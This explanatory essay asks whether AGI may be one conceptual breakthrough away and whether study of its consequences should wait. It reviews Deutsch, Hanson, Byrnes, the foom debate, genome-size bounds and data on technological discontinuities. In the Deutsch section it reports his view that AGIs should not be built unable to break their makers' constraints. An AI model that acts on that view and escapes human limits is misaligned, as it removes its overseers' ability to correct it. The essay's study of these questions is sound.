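# Could the design for artificial general intelligence be one discovery away, and is it too early to study the consequences?

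## What exactly is being argued?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Computer scientists have pursued it since the middle of the twentieth century, and for most of that time nobody had a design that looked close to sufficient. Some people see this ignorance as a reason for alertness. If only one idea is missing, somebody could have it in any year, so AGI may be close. Others conclude nearly the opposite, that there is little point in studying what AGI will do while nobody knows what it will be like. A third group wants the study to begin regardless of when AGI might arrive. Writers often conflate these positions, partly because they use the same words for different things.

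### Definitions

AGI has no single accepted definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, list eight definitions and mostly use an economic one: systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Different AGI Software*, requires near-human competence across almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, a range closer to the abilities of a nation than to those of a firm. The physicist David Deutsch, in a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people, and that a program that lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people is not an AGI. A program that could do the work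 of accountants, translators and most programmers but never produced a new explanation might pass the economic test but would fail Deutsch's.

These differences move dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the similar-sounding full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. "Arrival" is equally ambiguous. It can mean the day a system first works in a laboratory, the day people use it widely, or the day it shows up in productivity and employment. In American factories, gains across the whole sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The claim that AGI could come with little notice concerns the day it first works.

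An *architecture* is the basic design of an AI system, meaning its structure and the way it learns, as distinct from its size and training data. The standard example is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It treats text as a sequence of fragments and computes, in each of its layers, how much each fragment should draw on the others. Training adjusts the numbers that determine these amounts. One transformer can be a thousand times larger than another and have the same architecture. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) uses "architectural" for any discrete change with big consequences. On that usage, the claim that architecture drives large jumps in ability is true by definition.

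A *paradigm* is a set of architectures and training methods that share one approach. Large language models are one example. Developers train a network to predict text, then train it further to be useful. The expert systems of the 1980s belonged to a different paradigm, in which people wrote down facts and rules by hand.

*Scaling* means adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without changing the basic design. Developers have increased the computing power behind the leading models roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, by Sarma and colleagues' account, and they have done so because the returns follow a fairly regular curve. Write *C* for computing power and *L* for the model's error at its training task. Then, approximately,

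*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Doubling *C* multiplies the error by 2^(−*b*), whatever the starting point. If *b* were 0.05, each doubling would remove about 3.4 per cent of the remaining error. The curve describes error at the training task, and how far a lower error carries a system towards general intelligence is a separate matter.

A *conceptual breakthrough* is a new idea that makes possible something that more computing power or engineering under the old ideas would not. Public-key encryption is an example. Before it, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first, and running the old ciphers on faster machines would not have removed that requirement. A commenter under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts public-key encryption with landing a man on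 the moon, which no single insight could have made possible. Many inventions fall somewhere in between. The transformer was a new idea, but much of its value came from how well it scaled, and historians could disagree about whether to call it a breakthrough or good engineering.

### The arguments in premise form

The argument that AGI may be one discovery away runs as follows.

1. A program on an ordinary computer could do everything that a human mind does.
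2. The part that programmers lack may be a single idea.
3. Nobody can predict when an idea will arrive.
4. Once somebody has the idea, a working system follows quickly.
5. So AGI may come at any time, with little notice.

Deutsch defends the first two premises, the first from physics and the second from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. The fourth usually goes unstated, but the conclusion needs it, because if the idea took thirty years of engineering to turn into a machine, we would have thirty years to prepare. People who expect a short interval often point to a *hardware overhang*, meaning existing computing power that a new design could use immediately. The conclusion is only that AGI may come soon. If it is right, we can't be certain that AGI is far off, but we still don't know how likely it is to come next year, and a planner needs at least a rough estimate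 of that.

A more cautious version of the argument is that AGI may be a few discoveries away. Open Philanthropy's staff, in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as deep learning, would solve most of the remaining problems. Hanson, who rejects this view, told them it assumes that the brain relies on relatively few algorithms or large-scale features, that one new insight into them could therefore improve AI a great deal and make later insights easier to find, and that a small number of such insights might be enough. The number of discoveries matters in practice because, if AGI needs three, anyone who recognises the first two has warning, unless the discoveries come in quick succession.

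Neither version implies "foom", the scenario its critics most often attack, in which one small team's AI improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world combined. A single discovery could produce a machine of only human ability that many firms copy within a year. Foom could also begin without a new idea, as Hanson allows, if a steadily growing system crossed some natural threshold of size.

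The *case for waiting* starts from the same ignorance.

1. Nobody knows the design of AGI.
2. Its consequences depend so closely on the design that nobody can work them out beforehand.
3. Once the design appears, there will be time and money enough to deal with the problems.
4. So the study should wait.

Hanson, the best-known defender of waiting, doesn't need a claim as strong as the second premise. He needs only the claim that study will be much more productive later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) argues that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they did concrete tasks, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis once such detail exists. But he accepts, in the comments under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, that a few people should keep watch and tell the rest of us if they see AGI coming. So the remaining disagreement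 is about how much work to do early, and what kind.

The *case for starting now* has this form.

1. The consequences of AGI could be very large, and some of them hard to reverse.
2. Nobody knows the date, and it could be soon.
3. Some useful work does not depend on knowing the design.
4. Starting too late would cost more than starting too early.
5. So the study should start now.

Sarma and colleagues compare the position to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack they think unlikely without first settling its probability. The comparison supports preparing despite an uncertain date. It gives weaker support to the idea that useful work can go ahead without knowing the design, because defence planners generally know what an attack looks like.

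People who want to study AGI's consequences now and people who would rather wait can agree that both its design and its arrival date are unknown. They disagree about whether anything worth knowing about those consequences holds across many possible designs, and about how much harm delay would do.

### Why one can accept one argument and reject another

Someone who believes AGI could arrive next year from an unknown direction can still favour waiting to study its consequences, because they think any work done before the direction is known would be guesswork. The possibility of a sudden arrival makes preparation more desirable, but it doesn't make preparation more feasible.

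Deutsch comes close to holding this combination of views. He finds it plausible that AGI is one idea away, "but it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". But he does not fear that AGI will arrive before people have the philosophy to live with it, because he thinks building it requires the same philosophical progress. He also thinks that designing AGIs that cannot break their makers' constraints, a familiar aim of early study, would amount to removing their creativity. In the introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the editor describes him as pleading for AGI to be left free to conjecture, which several other contributors to the book would consider dangerous.

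The opposite combination is easier to find. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* lists grounds for early work that don't depend on a sudden discovery. For example, human property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and machines, even if the gap opens across the whole economy over some years. The author adds in the comments that the safest approaches may depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century even if work began at once. If so, there is reason to start now even if AGI is distant.

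Hanson once proposed studying the consequences early, even though he doubted the breakthrough. His grant proposal, which Open Philanthropy hosts, distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: emulations of human brains, a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, and "a more dramatic breakthrough in mind design architecture". He asked for three years to work out the likely results of the steady route in a world of many competing systems. This is consistent with his objection to early work, which is mainly to designing controls for a machine that nobody has built, rather than to forecasting what a gradual transition would do to an economy.

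On controls, though, Hanson does connect the arguments. In a 2017 post, he argues that if foom is unlikely, working on AI risk now may have much less social value, because law, competition and social norms can deal with problems that grow slowly. When pressed in the LessWrong comments, he said more precisely that waiting is compatible with fast change as long as there is enough warning and resources can move quickly enough. That seems the right way to state the connection. The possibility of a single discovery matters to planners because it may remove the warning. Anyone who thinks the warning would be too short anyway, or that we have already had it, can leave that possibility out of their reasoning.

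The premises also call for different sorts of evidence. Some are about the nature of intelligence: whether a program can match a mind, how many ideas that takes, and how far a mind's behaviour depends on the details of its design. The history of invention offers evidence on how unpredictably ideas arrive, how soon working machines follow them, and whether societies have usually had time to correct problems after seeing them. The rest are planning questions about how large the stakes are, whether money buys more study later, and whether acting too late would do more harm than acting too soon. Facts are less able to settle these. As Sarma and colleagues observe, two people with identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently because they want different things or tolerate different risks.

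### Where the debate came from

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over many of these points on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in ability at some point, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson replied that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, but suggested that it might lack only one idea. When Hanson restated the case for waiting in June 2022, he wrote that people had only vague ideas of what economically important AI would look like. ChatGPT appeared that November and had 100 million users within two months.

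Large language models changed what "one breakthrough away" means. In 2012 Deutsch thought the missing idea was the core of AGI, and that without it programmers had not made a start. In 2026 the phrase means one breakthrough away from systems that already do a good deal of human cognitive work, so the missing idea would add to those systems or replace them. Many people now think no idea is missing. Sarma and colleagues call the choice between scaling existing designs and finding fundamentally new ones "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. They associate confidence in scaling with AGI dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the belief that deep learning has hit fundamental limits with dates in the 2050s or later.

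The case for waiting has changed too. People who think scaled-up language models will become AGI can no longer argue that the design is unknown, because companies already sell early versions of it that researchers can study. People who expect AGI to require a new paradigm can still make that argument, and they are often the ones who expect AGI to take longest.

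## Could a single idea be all that is missing?

The argument that AGI may be one discovery away depends on the claim that what people have and programs lack is simple enough for somebody to think of. Deutsch bases this claim on physics and human evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, bases it on brain anatomy and the size of the genome.

### From universal computation to a missing idea

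Deutsch starts from the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer if it runs a suitable program. In the 2012 essay, as the Oxford Martin School abridged it, he concludes that the known laws of physics extend this to every physical object, so some program can emulate whatever an object does, in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. Deutsch rejects the philosopher John Searle's suspicion that the computer is just the latest metaphor for the mind, after steam engines and telegraphs, because universality follows from physics. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview from 2025, he adds that a person can simulate a universal computer by mental arithmetic, so a brain is at least as versatile as a computer. He thinks it isn't more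 versatile, because no known model of computation is more powerful than a universal computer.

A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the essay, remarks that if the brain produces general intelligence, a machine presumably can too. Both arguments show only that a suitable program exists, so Deutsch needs another argument to show that it is short. The program might be a few pages long, or it might have to track every molecule in a brain.

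David Deutsch looks for the missing idea in the ability to create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In a 2019 essay, he imagines somebody watching an elder make a fire. The elder cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. To copy a new and complex procedure like this, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. Apes, he argues, copy each other without understanding the purpose, so they can copy only fairly simple behaviour. He thinks statistical learning can't create explanations, because it can only adjust or choose among existing guesses. For the same reason, he expects AGI researchers to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. An AGI would have to invent its own objectives and revise them as it worked.

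*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, contains the objection that all information in a brain is either built in or comes from past experience, which includes what parents and teachers tell us. Deutsch could accept this, since his question is where candidate explanations come from. But current AI systems generate candidates too. A language model can produce a thousand attempts at a problem, and a checking program can throw out the bad ones. That looks like a crude form of conjecture and criticism, and it is hard to rule out in advance that such a process could produce an idea that was not in its training data.

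Deutsch argues that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the instructions for doing it must lie among the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer can't be all that difficult once people look for the right thing, and that a single idea might be enough.

The chimpanzee genome published in 2005 differs from the human genome by about 35 million single letters. An efficient list of these differences, with their positions, would take up about 40 megabytes. Most of the differences probably have no effect on the brain. If only one in a hundred did, the list would shrink to 400 kilobytes, about as much as ten thousand lines of program code, which is still a lot for one idea, though small for a mind.

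The list also includes only the changes that would add the ability to explain things to an ape's brain, which can already see, remember, find its way and control a body. A programmer who had the list but no artificial ape would have nothing to apply the changes to. Deutsch could reply that the ability to explain is a separate program that depends little on the ape's other abilities. That may be true, but we can't tell from the DNA comparison.

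A small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees also doesn't have to mean that human brains work on a new principle. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a few mutations that kept brain cells dividing for longer could account for much of the increase. If size made the difference, human evolution would be an example of scaling. Deutsch rules this out because he thinks explaining differs in kind from anything apes do, but people who think it differs only in degree can accept the same genetic evidence without concluding that an idea is missing.

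Deutsch's account of prehistory casts doubt on another premise, that a working system follows quickly once somebody has the idea. He infers from their tools that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could already create explanations, yet technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks creativity evolved to help people take in their elders' culture, and that early societies ruthlessly suppressed any other use of it. Small populations may also have slowed progress, though Deutsch doubts they were the main cause. On either explanation, people had the right program for thousands of generations but produced little new technology with it. A laboratory might likewise have the core of an AGI and see nothing remarkable until the system had learned from a rich enough culture. A machine built now could read most of what people have ever written, so the wait should be much shorter,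 but we can't assume it would be zero.

### Deutsch's position in 2026

Large language models (LLMs) have not changed Deutsch's mind. He told Sana's interviewers that he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help and hopes they will go further, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. In his view, people, chess engines and language models all run on equivalent hardware, and AGI is the one kind of program that nobody understands even in principle. On 30 July 2026 he led a discussion titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme. He does not predict that the missing idea will come soon. The summary of an undated Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence talk, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, lists among his points that AGI is inevitable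 but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent.

Sana's interviewers asked what would count as a sign. Deutsch said it would be a theory, in a book or a paper, that explained what general intelligence is, so that any program with the property it described would be an AGI. If he is right, the world would get some warning, because the theory would be public before anyone had built an AGI. How much warning would depend on how hard the program was to write and whether the discoverer published the theory.

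Deutsch has also accepted a test of general intelligence that doesn't require a theory of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, because a GPT-8 would presumably descend from today's language models, and its makers could build it without any theory of what intelligence is. He emphasizes the choice of problem because he thinks human thought consists mainly in choosing motivations and only secondarily in acting on them.

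### Byrnes and the uniform cortex

Byrnes argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers that differ in their neuron types and connections. Byrnes infers from this regularity that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm. In his account, the algorithm starts from random settings, and one patch of cortex comes to handle vision while another comes to handle language because they receive different inputs.

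Nobody knows what the algorithm is. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that a complete and correct theory could run on a computer and would do what the human cortex does, from seeing to founding companies. No existing simulation comes close to this. He concludes that at least one learning algorithm capable of general intelligence remains undiscovered, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

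Byrnes also argues that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has much to do with survival on the African savannah. They could not have done so if the brain had needed a separate inherited tool for each. By analogy, he expects that a single AGI design could learn to run a restaurant or control an unfamiliar robot by trying, as people do, without developers gathering data for each job.

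This is also his reason for expecting a short time between the idea and the machine. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself from a random start. He says that bringing such a system up to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. He guesses that a new kind of AI with a simple core would need between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. These estimates assume that the core is simple, so they aren't evidence that it is.

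In the argument from range, Byrnes credits the individual brain with work that many brains did together. Rockets took many generations of people who could read what earlier ones had written and correct their mistakes. Farming was also less of a leap than Byrnes suggests. In *Against the Grain*, the anthropologist James C. Scott describes how hunter-gatherers burned land and encouraged useful plants long before anyone lived by agriculture. Byrnes's better example is the deaf children of Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar although nobody had taught them one, which imitation can't explain. But they did it as a community, and deaf children who grow up without other signers usually develop much simpler systems of gesture.

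### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

That would nearly fit on a compact disc. It is an upper bound on the design a person inherits through DNA. The share that describes the brain must be smaller because, as Byrnes points out, the same roughly 25,000 genes also specify hair follicles and everything else in the body. Much of the genome is also repetitive, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* puts its content at only 30 to 100 million bytes.

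The adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. So genes can't contain a wiring diagram of the adult brain. They must contain rules by which a brain grows and then learns, and this part of the argument seems sound.

The rules could still be complicated. Thirty megabytes, the lowest of these figures, is as much as 750,000 lines of program code. A design that size could contain hundreds of separate mechanisms, and somebody might have to discover each one. The bound is equally consistent with a single core idea and with a great many.

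Biologists also object that the genome isn't the whole design. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* attacks the futurist for using genome size to estimate how much code a simulated brain would need. Genes act inside cells, and a brain develops through a long history of interactions among a few hundred billion cells. The article gives the example of RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. The genetic code uses three letters for each amino acid, so the recipe for RHEB takes up 138 bytes, or about 12 under Kurzweil's compressed estimate. A programmer couldn't learn from either number what the protein does, because that depends on how it folds and how it interacts with tens of thousands of others. AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, but the interactions remain much harder to work out.

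The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the genome's language is the chemistry of a living cell. A short instruction in that language could become a long one on a computer. This objection rules out any plan to read the brain's algorithm from its DNA. It weakens Byrnes's argument less, because a programmer needs only the learning method and can ignore the chemistry that carries it out, just as someone can write a calculator program without simulating a calculator's transistors.

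Upbringing is a bigger gap in the estimate. A child has a body that gives constant feedback, drives such as hunger and curiosity that direct attention, and adults who introduce things in a sensible order. The genome supplies some of this, but the child's surroundings and other people supply the rest. If much of what makes a mind general comes from these things, a researcher could implement the right algorithm for the cortex, run it and get nothing interesting.

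### Simple to state, hard to find

Even if the core is short, people could take a very long time to find it. There are 2^*n* different programs of *n* bits. For *n* = 100, which is about thirteen characters of text, that is roughly 1.3 × 10^30 programs, and a machine that tested a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. For a program of one kilobyte, the number has more than 2,400 digits. If many programs would work, the search gets proportionally shorter, but nobody knows how many would.

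Researchers search by improving on things that half work, as evolution did. That requires half-working versions of the missing idea, and both Deutsch and Byrnes give reasons to think there are few. Deutsch doubts that a program gets closer to being a person as it gets better at passing for one, so test scores can't guide the search. Byrnes thinks his new kind of AI will look like an obscure research topic until it is nearly complete. A lack of half-working versions supports the claim that AGI could come with little notice, since outsiders would see no steady improvement. But it would also leave researchers with little to guide them, so the idea would be harder to find and would probably come later.

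Byrnes argues that a simple idea can be hard to find. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied an elegant framework. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He sees no reason why a proof would have to be complicated, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. The first solution to a problem also doesn't have to be the simplest, so developers could build a complicated AGI before anyone noticed the simple idea that would have worked instead.

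### A mind made of many tools

Hanson rejects the idea of a core. He thinks a mind is general because it has a very large number of powerful tools, none of them fully general, and a lot of detailed knowledge. Better tools make a better mind, but no single insight improves them all. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, argued similarly in a 2015 essay that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to be discovered. He thought that whatever makes a program good at one kind of problem makes it worse at others, so evolution produced intelligent animals by adding more and more specialised programs.

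Tooby's trade-off is real across all logically possible problems, because no learning method can beat the average on all of them. But the world contains only a small and orderly selection of those problems. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and nearby things tend to be alike. A method that exploits such regularities could do well at almost everything people care about and fail only at problems that never come up.

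Animals give the many-tools view better support. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that most animals spend little time learning and still do very well. Bees hatch knowing how to pollinate, and flies hatch knowing how to escape a swatter, because their DNA encodes the necessary structures. But humans learn far more than flies, and Byrnes applies his claim mainly to the cortex, which he accepts works with other parts of the brain. The two views are compatible if the cortex is a general learner that depends on many inherited mechanisms elsewhere to guide what it learns. In that case, the cortex's algorithm would be a major discovery, but only one of several that AGI needs.

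Language models complicate every position in this debate. One architecture, trained mostly to predict text, has produced systems that translate, write software and prove theorems, without anyone designing a module for each task. This is roughly what Tooby said could not happen. Hanson answers that the training text already contains the tools that people accumulated over thousands of years, so the content is complex even though the method is simple.

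Language models may already have the algorithm that Deutsch and Byrnes think is missing. The writer Robert Wright, interviewed by Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, thinks that language models perform the core functions of the human mind. The scientists who named the field in 1956 expected to need precise descriptions of human thought first, but these turned out to be unnecessary. Gustav Söderström, one of Sana's interviewers, made a related argument to Deutsch. He said that engineers loosely copied the brain's neurons and got something whose output looks like ours, so the simplest explanation is that it does what we do. Deutsch denied that it does what we do at all, because creating knowledge is different from applying knowledge that already exists.

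Some of Byrnes's critics add that the cortex and a language model both seem to build a large predictive model of the world. They suggest that language models lack a counterpart to the structures beneath the cortex. If so, developers could add the missing part to existing systems and would not need a new paradigm. The critics also point out that several architectures quite different from the transformer perform about as well, which suggests that scale matters more than the details of the algorithm. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers train all of these systems in much the same way, which may give them the same limit.

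Byrnes had already responded to this line of thought, arguing that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them. His argument is least convincing in mathematics, where a computer can check every step and developers can train models on the results, so a model can learn from proofs no person wrote. A new proof alone would not satisfy Deutsch, who would also ask why the system had chosen that problem. No proof could meet Byrnes's standard, which is that an AI write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

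## Have big advances come from single breakthroughs?

Neither physics nor the genome settles how many ideas AGI needs, so people on both sides also argue from the history of invention. Hanson uses *lumpiness* to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Outsiders should see AGI coming if it takes thousands of small steps, but if a single step covers most of the distance, that step could come in almost any year and they may notice little beforehand.

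### Hanson's evidence for smooth progress

Hanson explains his evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He starts with citations because they are among the most concrete measures available of lumpiness, or how much progress comes from a few big advances. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The distribution looks much the same in every field, so he sees no sign that some kinds of research are much lumpier than others.

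Machines show a similar pattern. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives have sometimes jumped since about 1800, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, was a jump, but he thinks computing had produced jumps of about that size for seventy years.

Progress is smooth partly because a large idea usually needs many small ones before it is much use. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804, but it was so heavy that it broke them. The first railway between two large cities opened in 1830, after engineers had developed stronger rails and better boilers.

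Hanson's other reason, given in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, is that large jumps in narrow fields average out over broad ones. Suppose overall progress is the average of progress in *n* independent fields, each varying from year to year with standard deviation σ. The average then has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so with 100 fields it varies a tenth as much as any one of them. Hanson considers "mental tasks" an even broader category than energy or transport, so he expects progress across it to be smoother still.

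The calculation depends on independence. If progress in any two fields has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

With ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation never falls below half of σ, no matter how many fields we include. An idea that improved every kind of thinking at once would produce this sort of correlation. So the averaging argument is strong if a mind is a collection of separate tools, as Hanson believes, but people who expect intelligence to have a simple core have no reason to accept its main assumption.

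Yudkowsky thinks a few key insights could let the first team that finds them take its AI far beyond every other system. Hanson thinks an insight normally gives its discoverer a lead in one area while rivals pull ahead in others, so a team would need an extraordinary run of luck to lead in everything. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued in 2008 that many people improve many technologies over decades, and that each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

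Competition between language-model companies has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. The computing power used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the industry were worth a factor of 7.5. Some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result, but such private advantages were mostly in small models, and a company could have one without taking the lead. Nearly all of these models were transformers, however, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead a company would get if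 it alone found a different paradigm.

### Perelman and the Wright brothers

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes rejects the argument from citations. His example is the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional shapes are equivalent to a sphere. It had gone unproved for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on work that Richard Hamilton had begun in the 1980s, so in hindsight the proof came in stages. But until it appeared, nobody knew whether Hamilton's approach would succeed or how many stages remained. Citations in mathematics have the same distribution as citations elsewhere, so that distribution can't rule out a sudden advance. Byrnes thinks it shows only that researchers work on many problems in many ways.

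He seems to be right. A citation records that a later author found a paper worth mentioning, and it doesn't measure how much closer the paper brought anyone to a particular goal. But mathematics may be a poor model for AGI in another respect. A conjecture with nine tenths of a proof is still unproved, whereas a machine with nine tenths of human abilities would be extremely useful, and its makers would probably sell it. The comparison works better if Deutsch is right that a program either can create explanations or can't.

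Byrnes also mentions the Wright brothers, who were obscure when they flew in 1903. Leading experts had not known how close powered flight was, and some people refused to believe in it even after public demonstrations. But the first flight lasted 12 seconds, and nobody flew nonstop across the Atlantic until 1919, so although the world had little warning that flight was possible, it had years to adjust as aircraft became useful. An AGI might improve much faster, since copying a program doesn't require a factory.

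### Jumps in technological trends

Either side can pick examples like these to suit its case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends, from the height of the tallest structure to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has gained 200. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

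Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. For some trends, the earlier data were too patchy or irregular for a jump to mean much. When the researchers counted only clear breaks with the past, 12 trends had a jump of more than a century, and ten events produced all of these jumps. Jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain them. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend.

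These results favour Hanson. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump quite low and found the arguments that AGI would be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. Jumps of more than a century occurred in 11 of 16 measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six measures of how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. We would expect this if lumps average out in broader measures, but six cases are too few to establish that they do.

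However, a jump in a trend doesn't always come from a breakthrough. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, mainly because somebody paid for a much taller one. Engineers already knew the methods from building iron bridges. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years early if we assume that ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if we fit a curve that steepens over time. Nuclear weapons, which released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend and are a better example of a jump that depended on a new scientific idea.

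Some famous discoveries produced no large jump. Penicillin did not advance the existing decline in American syphilis deaths by as much as ten years. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though that comparison uses only two years of earlier competition results. AlexNet mattered mostly because of the work that followed it. An idea can also change the speed of progress. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

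AI Impacts left out jumps in which a quantity first rises above zero. Deutsch would say that today's programs still have zero ability to create explanations. If he is right, we can infer little about when AGI will arrive from how often existing trends jump.

### Where AI's own progress came from

Older studies of AI mostly support the view that progress is smooth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review in which Katja Grace examined several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, usually through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, partly because people notice problems on which progress is fast.

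Progress in language models looks more concentrated in a few large advances. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the savings came from, they trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power each version needed. Most refinements saved less than a factor of two. Because the savings overlapped, everything they tested, including the switch to the transformer, saved a combined factor of 7.9 at this small scale, rather than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings.

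Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one fragment at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. They extended the curves to estimate an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023, the latter for an early form of the transformer.

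A small difference in exponents can produce this pattern. Take the error above the minimum that any model could reach, and suppose it equals *a*₁*C*^(−*b*₁) for the old design and *a*₂*C*^(−*b*₂) for the new one, where *C* is computing power and *b*₂ is larger than *b*₁. If the new design matches the old one with *f* times less computing power, then

*a*₁*C*^(−*b*₁) = *a*₂(*C*/*f*)^(−*b*₂), so *f* = *k* × *C*^(1 − *b*₁/*b*₂),

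where *k* is a constant. If *b*₁ were 70 per cent of *b*₂, the saving would double each time *C* grew tenfold.

In total, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a saving of about 3,360-fold. Besides the 352-fold from the transformer, this includes 3.7-fold from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data, and 2.6-fold from smaller refinements. Because savings multiply, they compared them by their logarithms. The transformer's share is

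log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72,

or 72 per cent. With the 2022 correction, two changes account for 88 per cent.

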